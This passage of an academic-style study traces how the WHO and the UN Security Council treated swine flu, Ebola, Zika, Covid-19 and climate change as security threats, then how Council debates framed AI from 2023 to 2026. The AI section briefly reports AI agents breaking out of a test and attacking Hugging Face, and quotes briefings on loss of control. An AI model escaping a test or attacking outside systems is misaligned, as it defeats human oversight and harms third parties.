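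These points justify raising an early alarm better than they justify keeping it at the highest level. Klaus Stöhr, who ran the WHO's pandemic planning until 2007, said that the plans had always assumed a severe event and that, in hindsight, moving to phase six so early had not been necessary. The scale measured only spread, but governments had tied it to measures that made sense only for a deadly virus. In 2013 the WHO issued new guidance advising countries to assess their own risk instead of automatically following the global phases.

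### Whether the emergency trap explains the record

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen present swine flu as an example of their "emergency trap", in which having emergency powers encourages further declarations of emergency. Consistent with this, the WHO declared an emergency less than two years after it gained the power to do so, and a small group made the decision in secret. The WHO also declared a pandemic even though, according to Flynn, China, Britain, Japan and about a dozen other governments had urged it to be very cautious about doing so.

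The example is weaker than it first appears, though. The declaration that activated the contracts used the influenza phases, which the WHO had introduced in the 1990s, before the 2005 regulations. The WHO would probably have raised an alarm anyway about a new virus that was killing young adults and had reached nine countries by the end of April. It had raised one over SARS without any emergency powers. Chan also seems not to have been eager to declare a pandemic, since she waited almost seven weeks after declaring the emergency.

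What happened afterwards is a fairer test. In *The oversecuritization of global health*, Wenham (2019) finds something like the trap in the Zika epidemic of 2015–16. The WHO declared an emergency over Zika soon after a large Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when health officials had come to expect new outbreaks to be treated as security threats. Infection is usually mild, but the WHO acted because of a suspected link to brain damage in newborns, which scientists had yet to establish, and worry about the coming Olympic Games in Brazil. Wenham also lists other things that writers have presented as threats to health security, including salty school lunches and Brexit. She fears that calling something a security threat will lose its force before a truly dangerous disease arrives.

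Wenham's other main case is an Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018. The WHO declared an emergency only in July 2019, after its committee had advised against one three times. This counts against the idea that habit makes the organisation more likely to declare emergencies, because the effect should have been stronger in 2018 than in 2014. She suggests that Congo's weak state and health system may partly explain the delay. The WHO was also slow to declare an emergency over the West African epidemic, taking from March to August 2014. It never declared one over MERS, a relative of SARS, although its committee met ten times to discuss it.

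By the end of 2024 the WHO had declared only eight emergencies in seventeen years, and outside reviewers have more often blamed it for acting too late than too soon. Fear of blame may explain this pattern better than the trap does. After critics attacked the WHO for overreacting to swine flu, it was slow to act on Ebola, and after they attacked it for that delay, it acted quickly on Zika. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen also expected officials to fear blame for waiting, but they gave less weight to the fear of being blamed for a false alarm.

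Ending an emergency seems to be harder than avoiding one. The WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still renewing it every three months more than ten years later. The WHO is also no longer the only body that can declare a health emergency. During the 2024 mpox outbreak, the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, declared a continental emergency before the WHO issued its global alert, as Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?* recounts. The WHO followed a day later. Having a second body that can declare an emergency makes it harder for the first to ignore a region's problem, but it may also make overreaction more likely.

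### The inquiries into swine flu

The first serious check on the WHO came from the Council of Europe, which has no authority over it. In December 2009 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and member of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, introduced a motion titled "Faked pandemics". The Assembly is made up of national parliamentarians, and its committee held two public hearings. The WHO sent Fukuda to answer questions but also called allegations of a fake pandemic "wrong and irresponsible" (Mara 2010, *WHO Lashes Out As Council Of Europe Preps Hearing On Flu Pandemic*).

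Flynn, a British member of parliament, wrote the committee's report. He found grave shortcomings in transparency and criticised the WHO for refusing to name its advisers. He did not establish that companies had influenced its decisions, and said the WHO's secrecy meant anyone who wanted to investigate had to rely on journalists. The Assembly adopted a resolution along these lines in June 2010.

Deshman (2011), in *Horizontal Review between International Organizations*, asked why the two organisations judged the same events so differently. She answers that members of parliament spoke for legislatures, whereas health ministries and other parts of the executive represent states at the WHO. The two organisations may also have disagreed about whom the WHO should answer to. The resolution had no legal force over the WHO and worked through publicity. In her reply to Rosa Raffaelli, a critic of her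 article, Deshman accepts that the Assembly is only the deliberative arm of the Council of Europe. *Pandemics, Science and Policy*, a book that compares the two organisations' accounts, describes the WHO's version as weak and ineffectual.

The WHO had meanwhile set up its own Review Committee under Harvey Fineberg, an American physician who had studied an earlier swine flu scare in the 1970s. Chan appointed the members, and Flynn complained that some of them, including the chair of the Emergency Committee, would be reviewing their own advice. The Review Committee held some sessions in public and heard outside critics. It found no direct evidence that industry had influenced decisions, but it criticised the WHO's secrecy and handling of conflicts of interest. The Assembly endorsed its findings, and the WHO has since published the names of its emergency committee members.

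Kreuder-Sonnen counts this as a partial rollback. The WHO lost some freedom in how it took advice, but the regulations did not change, and the director-general could still declare an emergency alone.

### Covid-19 and the new rules

Covid-19 showed how much the WHO's influence depends on governments. Tedros, its director-general, declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, a week after his committee had split on the question. He advised against restrictions on travel and trade, but many states imposed them anyway. Some governments did little until 11 March, when he called the outbreak a "pandemic", a word with no legal meaning in the regulations. The WHO now had a legal basis for disclosing an outbreak that a government was hiding, but in January Tedros praised China for its openness. He may have judged that his staff would otherwise get no access.

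In 2021, an independent panel that the WHO had set up at the Assembly's request found that the regulations hindered a rapid response more than they helped it. The panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and to investigate at short notice in any country. Farhatiar (2024), in *The World Health Organization in Crisis*, examined speeches and policy documents and concluded that the organisation had presented Covid-19 as a global security threat to justify wider authority and a new treaty.

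Governments accepted that pandemics were a threat but granted the WHO little of the proposed authority. They negotiated changes to the regulations and a separate pandemic agreement at the same time, and quarrelled over money, the sharing of vaccines and how to supervise compliance. The Assembly adopted a much reduced set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024 (World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024)). States had dropped a proposal to delete the word "non-binding" from the definition of the WHO's recommendations. The amendments also left out the short-notice investigations that the panel had proposed.

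The main change is a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The text published by the Council of the EU defines it as an existing kind of emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets further conditions. The disease must be, or be at high risk of, spreading widely, overwhelming health systems, and seriously disrupting society or the economy. It must also require stronger international action. These conditions largely answer the complaint of 2009, because wide spread alone is no longer enough. The director-general still decides whether to declare the emergency, but gains no power to order anything.

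The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for every state that had not rejected them by 19 July. The United States rejected them on 18 July, according to ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025). The US government objected that they expanded the WHO's role in emergencies and that the public had had too little say. The Council of the EU (2025) had invited EU members to accept the amendments without reservations where they concerned common EU rules, but Italry rejected them too. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, considers the American rejection misguided and reports that the few other states that rejected the amendments mostly did so to assert national sovereignty over health. The objection is hard to reconcile with the text, which leaves the WHO's advice as optional as before.

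The Assembly adopted the pandemic agreement in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions. The agreement covers prevention, technology transfer and a system in which countries share samples of dangerous viruses and manufacturers set aside part of their vaccine production for the WHO. Unlike the regulations, it binds only states that ratify it, and it needs sixty ratifications to enter into force. States must also agree on an annex about sharing samples before anyone can sign. One clause states that nothing in the agreement allows the WHO to dictate national laws or to impose lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans. It is unusual for governments to list powers an organisation lacks, and the clause reflects how strongly opponents had campaigned against the agreement as a transfer of sovereignty.

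### Leaving

The United States rejected the amendments and also left the WHO. President Donald Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The WHO's constitution has no clause on withdrawal, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave as well.

Resentment of the WHO's new authority explains only part of this decision. Trump had first given notice of withdrawal in July 2020, before anyone had drafted the amendments or the agreement, and his successor, Joe Biden, cancelled it. In 2020 Trump mainly accused the organisation of being too deferential to China, which was a complaint that it had too little independence rather than too much power. In the 2025 order he again criticised its handling of Covid-19 and objected to the size of the American contribution.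 The order also ended American participation in the talks on the agreement and the amendments. American policy had changed with the administration. In 2022 the Biden administration had proposed amendments that would have strengthened the WHO's position against a state that concealed an outbreak.

The departure of the United States, the WHO's largest donor, weakened the organisation. In May 2025 the Assembly approved a budget for the next two years about a fifth smaller than the one first proposed. The WHO cut staff and programmes, so it has fewer people to verify reports and help with outbreaks, even if its legal powers have not changed. The United States also lost its vote and much of its influence over the rules that other countries will follow.

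The Soviet Union and its allies stopped taking part in the WHO in 1949 and returned in the mid-1950s. Because a large donor can leave, it has more influence than its single vote in the Assembly gives it, and the WHO can exercise less authority over it. By contrast, the Security Council's Resolution 1540 has no opt-out period, and a government would have to leave the UN to escape the Council's authority altogether. Only Indonesia has tried to leave, in 1965, and it returned the following year.

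## Ebola accepted and climate change refused by the Security Council

In September 2014 the Security Council declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, the first time it had done so for a disease outbreak. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate change, although the draft did not declare climate change such a threat. More than half of the UN's members sponsored each text, and neither text ordered any government to do anything.

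### What counts as a threat to the peace

Article 39 gives no criteria for a threat to the peace. Besides terrorism and the spread of weapons, the Council has found such threats in civil wars, such as those in the Congo, Liberia and Somalia. When it authorised states to pursue pirates into Somali waters in 2008, it found that piracy was aggravating the threat already posed by the situation in Somalia, but not that piracy was itself a threat to the peace.

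The best-known judicial discussion of Article 39 comes from the case of Duško Tadić, the first defendant at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the Council created under Chapter VII in 1993. Tadić argued that the Council had no power to set up a criminal court. Five appeal judges rejected his challenge on 2 October 1995, according to the ICTY press release *Appeals Chamber Judges unanimously confirm the Tribunal's jurisdiction* (1995).

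The judges first had to decide whether they could examine the Council's decision. The ICTY held that they could, because their jurisdiction over Tadić depended on that decision. In a separate opinion, one ICTY judge disagreed, arguing that threats to the peace are political questions about which judges trained only in law are "really ignorant".

The appeal judges held that the Council has very wide discretion under Article 39. They thought judges could more easily define an act of aggression than a threat to the peace, which is "more of a political concept". But the Council was created by a treaty and is not above the law. Article 24 of the Charter requires it to follow the UN's purposes and principles, so a finding under Article 39 must at least be consistent with them.

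That limit exists but is loose, because the UN's purposes include cooperation on economic, social and humanitarian problems as well as peace, and few dangers fall clearly outside them. The judges did not have to say where the limit lies, because the war under way in Yugoslavia was a threat to the peace under any interpretation and Tadić had stopped disputing the point. States also cannot routinely appeal to a court against the Security Council's finding that a threat to the peace exists. The judges quoted the International Court of Justice's statement that it has no general power to review decisions of other UN organs.

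The judges also explained that once the Council has found a threat, it may order measures or only make recommendations. It chose recommendations for Ebola.

### Resolution 2177

The WHO declared its own emergency over Ebola in August 2014. By mid-September it knew of more than 5,500 infections and 2,500 deaths, and its director-general, Margaret Chan, told the Council that these figures were vast underestimates. Cases were doubling about every three weeks. A Médecins Sans Frontières health worker, speaking by video from Liberia's capital, said his treatment centre had to turn away patients, who were dying at its front door. The presidents of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea had already written to the UN asking for a coordinated international response.

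On 18 September, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2177, which the United States had proposed. The United Nations press release *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) contains the full text and summaries of the speeches. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, said that 130 countries had co-sponsored the resolution, more than any earlier one. Scrip's *Ebola*, a pharmaceutical trade press report, gives the number as 134.

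In the preamble, the Council finds that the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" is a threat to international peace and security. This finding is much narrower than those of 2001 and 2004, which covered all international terrorism and all proliferation. It concerns the size of one outbreak, not epidemics or even Ebola in general, so it would lose its basis when the outbreak ended.

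The preamble also connects the disease to the Council's usual work by warning that the outbreak could reverse progress in building peace and lead to civil unrest and a worse security climate. Liberia and Sierra Leone had both emerged from civil wars about a decade earlier, and UN peacekeepers were still in Liberia. France's ambassador cited this history as a particular reason to treat the epidemic as a threat to the peace. Colombia, which was not on the Council, replied that the crisis was not strictly a security matter and that the General Assembly should decide who was competent to deal with it.

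Resolution 2177 never mentions Chapter VII, and the only thing the Council "decides" in it is to keep the matter on its agenda. Everything else is a request:

- States should lift general travel and border restrictions that isolated the affected countries.
- Airlines and shipping companies should keep their routes open.
- States should send field hospitals, laboratories, staff and aircraft.
- States should carry out the WHO's temporary recommendations.
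- The three governments should speed up diagnosis, isolation, treatment and public education.

The Council urged states to follow the WHO's recommendations, though it could have ordered them to. An order would have made this optional advice binding under Article 25 and given the WHO's director-general considerable power over national borders. The request to airlines was unusual because it addressed companies directly, but it did not bind them either.

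Pavone, in *Infectious Diseases as a New Threat to International Peace and Security*, concludes that the resolution was less revolutionary than many scholars thought. He places its requests under Article 40, on provisional measures. That seems a poor fit, since Article 40 is meant to stop a dispute from getting worse without prejudice to the parties' claims, and an epidemic has no parties. Article 39 already allows recommendations. But the choice of article makes little practical difference, because the resolution gave no state a new duty.

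### What changed in West Africa

Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, not the Security Council, set up UNMEER, the UN's first emergency health mission, to coordinate UN agencies' work against Ebola. ASIL's *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* records that he announced his decision in letters dated 17 September, the day before the Council's vote. The General Assembly welcomed the mission on 19 September, and the mission closed the following July. The United States had also announced before the vote that it would send 3,000 troops. The resolution probably helped attract money and attention, since many delegates announced contributions at the meeting, but much of the response was already on its way.

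Many governments ignored the request about travel. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, searched government and news websites in 2015 and wrote to embassies where the information was unclear. Of the 187 states with consistent data, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola and another 15 imposed other substantial restrictions, together nearly a third. *Ebola*, a medical article on whether the response was justified, reports that Liberia's incoming flights fell from 27 a week to six, which held up medical supplies and experts as well as tourists.

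Some of these restrictions predated the resolution, so not all of them show a government disregarding a new request, but Australia's clearly does. As a Council member, Australia voted for the resolution, and its ambassador told the meeting that blanket travel restrictions made it harder to fly in medical staff. In late October, Australia stopped processing visa applications from the affected countries.

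*Ebola Virus Disease*, an article on quarantine law, reports that the WHO had counted 28,616 cases and 11,310 deaths by June 2016. Member states responded to criticism of the WHO's performance mainly with resources. *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (Heath 2016) notes that in May 2015 they created a contingency fund and an emergency health workforce. Neither gave the WHO power to override a travel ban. The Council unanimously accepted Ebola as a security threat, but this securitisation gave neither it nor the WHO new power over states.

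### The climate draft of 2021

The Council first debated climate change in 2007. It later mentioned the effects of warming in resolutions on particular places, including Somalia, Mali and Iraq. But the 2021 draft would have been its first resolution devoted to climate and security, according to PBS's *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security*. Germany and nine other Council members had prepared a similar text in 2020 but never put it to a vote, because China, Russia and the United States resisted it.

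Ireland and Niger revived the idea in September 2021. Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021) describes the negotiations. In October, twelve of the fifteen members supported the approach and asked for only minor changes. In late November, China, India and Russia formally objected in nearly identical letters. The sponsors then dropped a proposal that the Secretary-General consider appointing a special representative on the subject, but the three states still did not support the text.

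The UN Security Council's *draft resolution* (2021) would have required little. It gave the Secretary-General two years to report on how climate change affected security in places already on the Council's agenda, and told him to make climate risk central to the UN's plans for preventing conflict. Peacekeeping staff would have received training within existing budgets. The draft contains no duty to cut emissions or pay for damage. Its preamble describes climate change as a "risk multiplier" and a "key risk to global peace, security, and stability", but does not determine that it is a threat to the peace. The preamble also recognises the UN's climate convention and the Paris Agreement as the main forums for negotiating the global response.

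The United Nations press summary *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* wrongly describes the Council as acting under Chapter VII when it voted. Neither the draft resolution nor the verbatim record mentions that chapter.

On 13 December, twelve members voted for the draft, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. Russia's veto defeated it, although 113 states had sponsored it.

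### The objections of Russia, India and China

The three governments explained themselves at the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021). Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, opposed a "generic, automatic connection" between climate change and international security. He argued that it would distract the Council from the real causes of wars, and that peacekeepers with a little training could not judge how climate change had affected a particular place. He also called the approach a ticking time bomb, because every country feels the effects of climate change and anyone could use them as a pretext to put an unwelcome government on the Council's agenda. His deputy had already warned publicly against using Chapter VII for climate matters.

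The text gave little reason for this fear, because it requested a report only on places the Council was already dealing with. Russia had a stronger case about what might come later, since the Council had imposed permanent duties based on its general findings on terrorism and proliferation.

India objected that the Council could act without most developing countries, whereas all states take part in the climate negotiations, which work by consensus. In 2004 it had made much the same complaint about the Council's lawmaking. India's ambassador, T. S. Tirumurti, pointed out that many Council members were among the main historical emitters, and suspected rich countries of using the security debate to distract from the climate finance they had promised but not delivered. The complaint about finance was fair, but the draft would not have moved any decision on emissions or money to the Council.

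China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, accepted that climate change could affect peace but said that how it did so was "far from clear". He said that droughts, food shortages and the unfair distribution of resources were more direct causes of conflict, and warned against the "securitization" of climate issues, a term scholars also use. Ireland replied that the evidence linking climate change to conflict was compelling. China had required less evidence in 2014, when it voted for the Ebola resolution based on a forecast that the disease might lead to unrest. Zhang also suggested that the Council use its "unique authority" to monitor whether developed countries were keeping their climate promises, which would have been a more intrusive role than any in the draft.

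Kenya voted for the draft but did not sponsor it, because it thought acting without consensus was risky. Its ambassador asked why countries that had weakened commitments at the Glasgow climate conference a month earlier were now so enthusiastic in New York. He called on the Council to have the courage to deal with the major emitters as well as the wars that climate change made worse.

### Why the outcomes differed

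| | Ebola, 2014 | Climate change, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Cases doubling about every three weeks | Damage building up over decades |
| Location | Mainly three small states, which had asked for help | Every region |
| Scope of the text | One outbreak | A lasting subject for the Council |
| Who would bear the burden | Donors, neighbouring states and airlines, all by request | UN staff at first, but possibly large emitters if the Council later went further |
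| Whether a permanent member stood to lose | No | Possibly, since all five are substantial emitters and Russia depends on oil and gas exports |
| Sponsors | 130 | 113 |
| Result | Adopted unanimously | Vetoed |

The two cases differ in too many ways to show by themselves which difference mattered most, but other resolutions help. Resolution 1540 dealt with terrorist attacks that might never happen, applied everywhere and placed heavy duties on every state, yet the Council adopted it unanimously. Slow or uncertain harm, worldwide scope and real burdens therefore do not always stop the Council from adopting a resolution. But the permanent members had written Resolution 1540 themselves and left their own arsenals out of it.

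Covid-19 shows that the speed of a crisis is not enough either. It spread faster and much further than Ebola, but the Council did not adopt a resolution on it until July 2020, after the United States and China had argued for months over whether to mention the WHO. Even then, the Council found only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" international peace and security, weaker wording than it had used for Ebola.

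The attitudes of the permanent members explain these results better than the nature of the danger does. The United States helped block the German climate draft in 2020 under President Trump and voted for the Irish and Nigerien one in 2021 under President Biden, although the science had hardly changed.

Russia's interest in the veto is harder to identify. It may have feared future pressure on its energy exports, or just wanted to keep the Council's agenda narrow. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, considers the veto predictable because Russia had often opposed widening that agenda. But Russia voted for the Ebola resolution, and in 2004 it argued that the Council was obliged to act on weapons of mass destruction. *Russia’s ‘nyet’ does not mean climate security is off the Security Council agenda*, a version of the same commentary published by NUPI, a Norwegian institute, notes that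 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes Russia, also adopted a decision on climate change in December 2021. The OSCE works by consensus and cannot impose binding sanctions, so Russia risked much less by agreeing there.

Russia, China and India also offered the Council a text on the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, that mentioned climate change among other causes of instability. Most members would not accept it as a substitute. Like the Ebola resolution, it covered only one part of the world, and might have passed for that reason. It would also have focused the Council on countries that suffer from climate change rather than those that cause most of it.

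## How AI has been presented as a security threat since 2023

Since 2023, Britain, the United States, South Korea and France have each held a meeting on AI while presiding over the Security Council. The presidency rotates monthly, and each president usually chooses the subject of one prominent meeting. All four held their meetings under the general heading "Maintenance of international peace and security", which does not commit members to the view that AI threatens the peace. The Council first took up climate change in the same way in 2007, and it did not vote on a draft resolution on climate and security until 2021.

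A speech at such a meeting can still be a securitising move, but most of those on AI have described a danger without asking for exceptional measures against it.

### The first three meetings

Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on the risks of AI on 18 July 2023. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, he said that AI would "fundamentally alter every aspect of human life" and warned that it could help governments and armed groups obtain weapons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, told members not to leave AI development to private companies alone. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and mentioned the IAEA as one possible model.

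The members' answers already differed. China wanted to keep AI from becoming a "runaway horse". The American delegate was more worried that governments might use it to censor or repress people. Russia's deputy ambassador questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at all, and preferred expert work in specialised forums, even if it took years. The discussion's title, in the transcript reproduced in Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*, put "opportunities" before "risks". The main requests were for common principles and a new agency, neither of which required the Council's own powers.

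Council members then discussed AI in Arria-formula meetings, which are informal and cannot take decisions. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) records that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised one on AI, hate speech and disinformation in December 2023. Switzerland organised another in May 2024 on how AI could help peace operations. In October 2024, again on Switzerland's initiative, the Council adopted a presidential statement on how scientific developments in general affect peace and security. Such a statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members but is not binding.

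In December 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired the second formal meeting. VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good* reports that he said AI has the capacity to threaten international peace and security, which is close to the wording of Article 39. His examples were cyberattacks that are more destructive and harder to trace, and repressive governments' surveillance of journalists. He made the comparatively mild request that states condemn and reject malicious uses of AI, and he pointed to the watermarks that American companies had promised and to a new network of national institutes for testing AI.

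The experts at that meeting disagreed about the danger. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li asked governments to act urgently and proposed an international research institute. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk". He wanted governments to harmonise their rules so that the rules would not hinder open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Meta was publishing such models, so he had an interest in the outcome, but he had held this view for years. Few delegates could judge the dispute themselves, and the experts' disagreement gave them little reason to accept drastic measures.

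Russia warned against rules led by the West. *AI is not a cake for a small group of people* (Zhang, 2024) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected to discriminatory barriers and to a small number of countries deciding how to govern AI. France suggested using AI to monitor whether states comply with sanctions, which is closer to the Council's daily work. The United States still wanted the UN to help govern AI. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, praised the United States for leading the General Assembly's first resolution on AI.

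By the third meeting, on 24 September 2025, American policy had changed with the administration. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", the American delegate said, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He called fixations on "so-called 'existential risks'" dangers to progress. He also presented broad overregulation as a security threat, arguing that it would concentrate AI in fewer hands and make its use for tyranny more likely.

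South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired that debate. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, quotes him comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which he described as the UN's central concern when it was founded eighty years earlier. Greece's prime minister made the same comparison and asked the Council to "rise to govern the age of AI". Pakistan's defence minister spoke of autonomous munitions in the country's recent fighting with India, Yemen's vice-president spoke of terrorists, and Somalia's president spoke of "digital colonialism". The speakers could all agree that AI affected security, but they were concerned about different problems, and a rule on weapons would not address a country's lack of data centres.

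The most specific proposals for the Council concerned military uses of AI, and none would have given it authority over a frontier developer. Poland's president said that the Council could lead on rules for AI in armed conflict. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted it to promote safeguards for human control over military AI, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. Guterres asked for a ban by 2026 on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

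Loss of control came up mainly in the briefing by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chaired an international scientific report on AI safety. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript, records him as saying that AI might surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years. He said AI could then operate irreversibly outside anyone's control, and that governments should plan for this and other bad outcomes "even if their probability is small". He asked for more research, more government oversight, and technical ways to verify agreements between states that do not trust each other.

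Three months later, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and international security with France, Denmark and Greece. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the four countries recognised both AI's potential and the significant risks of its irresponsible use. They were four of the Council's fifteen members, and only France among them had a veto, which shows how small a group wanted to keep AI on its agenda.

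### Four briefings in September 2026

A year later, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate, compared with speeches by five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Secretary-General had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats. In July, AI agents from the American developer OpenAI had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. A new UN scientific panel had just published an account of the attack.

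France convened the Security Council on 23 September, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Bengio, now co-chair of the UN panel, spoke alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what each proposed.

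| Speaker | Main dangers | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN scientific panel | Catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, loss of control | A common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting, agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Loss of control, concentration of power | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities |
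| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Misuse, especially for biological weapons, and loss of control | Narrow agreements that every state can support, ways to verify commitments, common tests, notice of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Unequal access to powerful AI | Disclosure of incidents, mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did, more open-source AI |

Bengio's briefing fits the Copenhagen School's description best. He said "This council faces an unprecedented threat" that no member could contain alone, and called the dangers "real and imminent" (both quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). According to Sada El-Balad's *مجلس الأمن يعقد جلسة رفيعة المستوى حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report, he also said that AI agents had recently done things that would have been crimes if people had done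 them. He insisted that the race between companies was their own choice and could be changed.

In twelve months, Bengio's language had moved from outcomes worth planning for despite a small probability to an imminent threat. In 2012, in work on climate policy, the political scientist Olaf Corry distinguished threats from risks. A threat is about to do harm, so the obvious response is to defend against it, whereas a risk is a condition that might make harm possible, which calls for precaution and long-term management. Corry called presenting an issue as a risk "riskification". Bengio spoke of a threat in 2026, but most of his remedies were still those for a risk. The most demanding was a licensing system for frontier AI, reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, which any government could introduce at home without the Council.

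Amodei, who spoke by video, was the most explicit about why the matter belonged before the Council. He said that misuse and loss of control were serious enough to concern it, and not only ministries of the economy or technology. Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic news report *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* also records his forecast that within another year or two, perhaps less, progress would produce what he called a country of geniuses in data centres. If managed poorly, he added, AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He said his company would slow down as much as safety required, but that no one company could manage the risks alone. Securitising speakers typically claim, as he did, that ordinary means will not be enough. However, his first suggestion was an agreement not to use AI to make biological weapons, which he chose because every state could support it.

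Altman warned that people might lose control of AI, or that one person, company or country might use the strongest models to impose its own view of the world on everyone else. He told the Council that OpenAI had already slowed its work unilaterally for safety reasons. He said companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. He also said that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions, and that governments accountable to their people should shape them.

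The makers of a dangerous technology rarely warn about it themselves. Wæver's typical speaker is a minister or general who warns of somebody else's actions. Altman and Amodei know their systems better than any diplomat does, and a company that asks for rules on its own product is more believable than one that asks for rules on a rival's. But rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply with them. Neither man could table a draft resolution, since only governments can do that.

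Delangue's company was the one the agents had attacked, yet dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying that "fear-based narratives are not the way to make the right decisions" about AI. He also objected to science-fiction imagery and to descriptions that make AI systems sound human. His company had used AI to defend itself, and it had chosen a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. This was a practical argument against treating powerful AI simply as a weapon to lock away, since the restrictions had hindered the defender too. Hugging Face distributes open models, so his recommendation, like the others', suited his business.

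Better information about incidents was the only request all four briefers shared. Defining an incident or agreeing on a test does not require Chapter VII. Imposing binding duties on states that refuse to report could require it, but the proposals were for cooperation and common standards.

### How the five permanent members replied

France accepted the most, arguing that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain and so falls within the Council's responsibilities. Barrot compared the present with the beginning of the atomic age and said the international community had to regulate AI now as it had once regulated the atom. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese report, reports that he wanted states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and build a global mechanism for governing AI. But he did not use France's presidency to put a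 draft resolution to a vote at the meeting.

Britain's new foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, also accepted the warning. He told the Council that the founders of the technology could not prevent disaster by themselves and that "we cannot ignore them". The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out a programme of testing, transparency and stronger defences against AI-enabled attacks. Miliband recalled that the Council was founded to deal with the greatest collective challenges of its time, but he expected progress through Britain's AI Security Institute and Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Britain wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" but did not ask the Council to impose them.

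The United States refused any new international authority. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI, which he had begun to call "superintelligence". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated the point to the Council. According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he said that the speed of progress was no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global structures. He thought the Council and similar bodies should share good practice to help countries build their own capacity.

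MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios told the Council his government had worked with developers on testing new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of security flaws, and clarified which existing laws applied to harmful uses. But he wanted national governments to decide how to regulate AI. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", he said, and he advised other governments to do the same. Like the American delegate in 2025, he treated liberty as what needed protection and a global regulator as one source of danger.

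China called for closer cooperation, better regulation and joint responses to emergencies. Fu Cong said that technology companies should submit to legal regulation and public oversight. He also accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their lead through monopoly, and warned that rival blocs with incompatible technical standards would seriously endanger global security. China thus presented American technology policy as part of the security threat. It also asked for open-source AI and wide participation, both of which would help China because its models are cheaper and more open than American ones.

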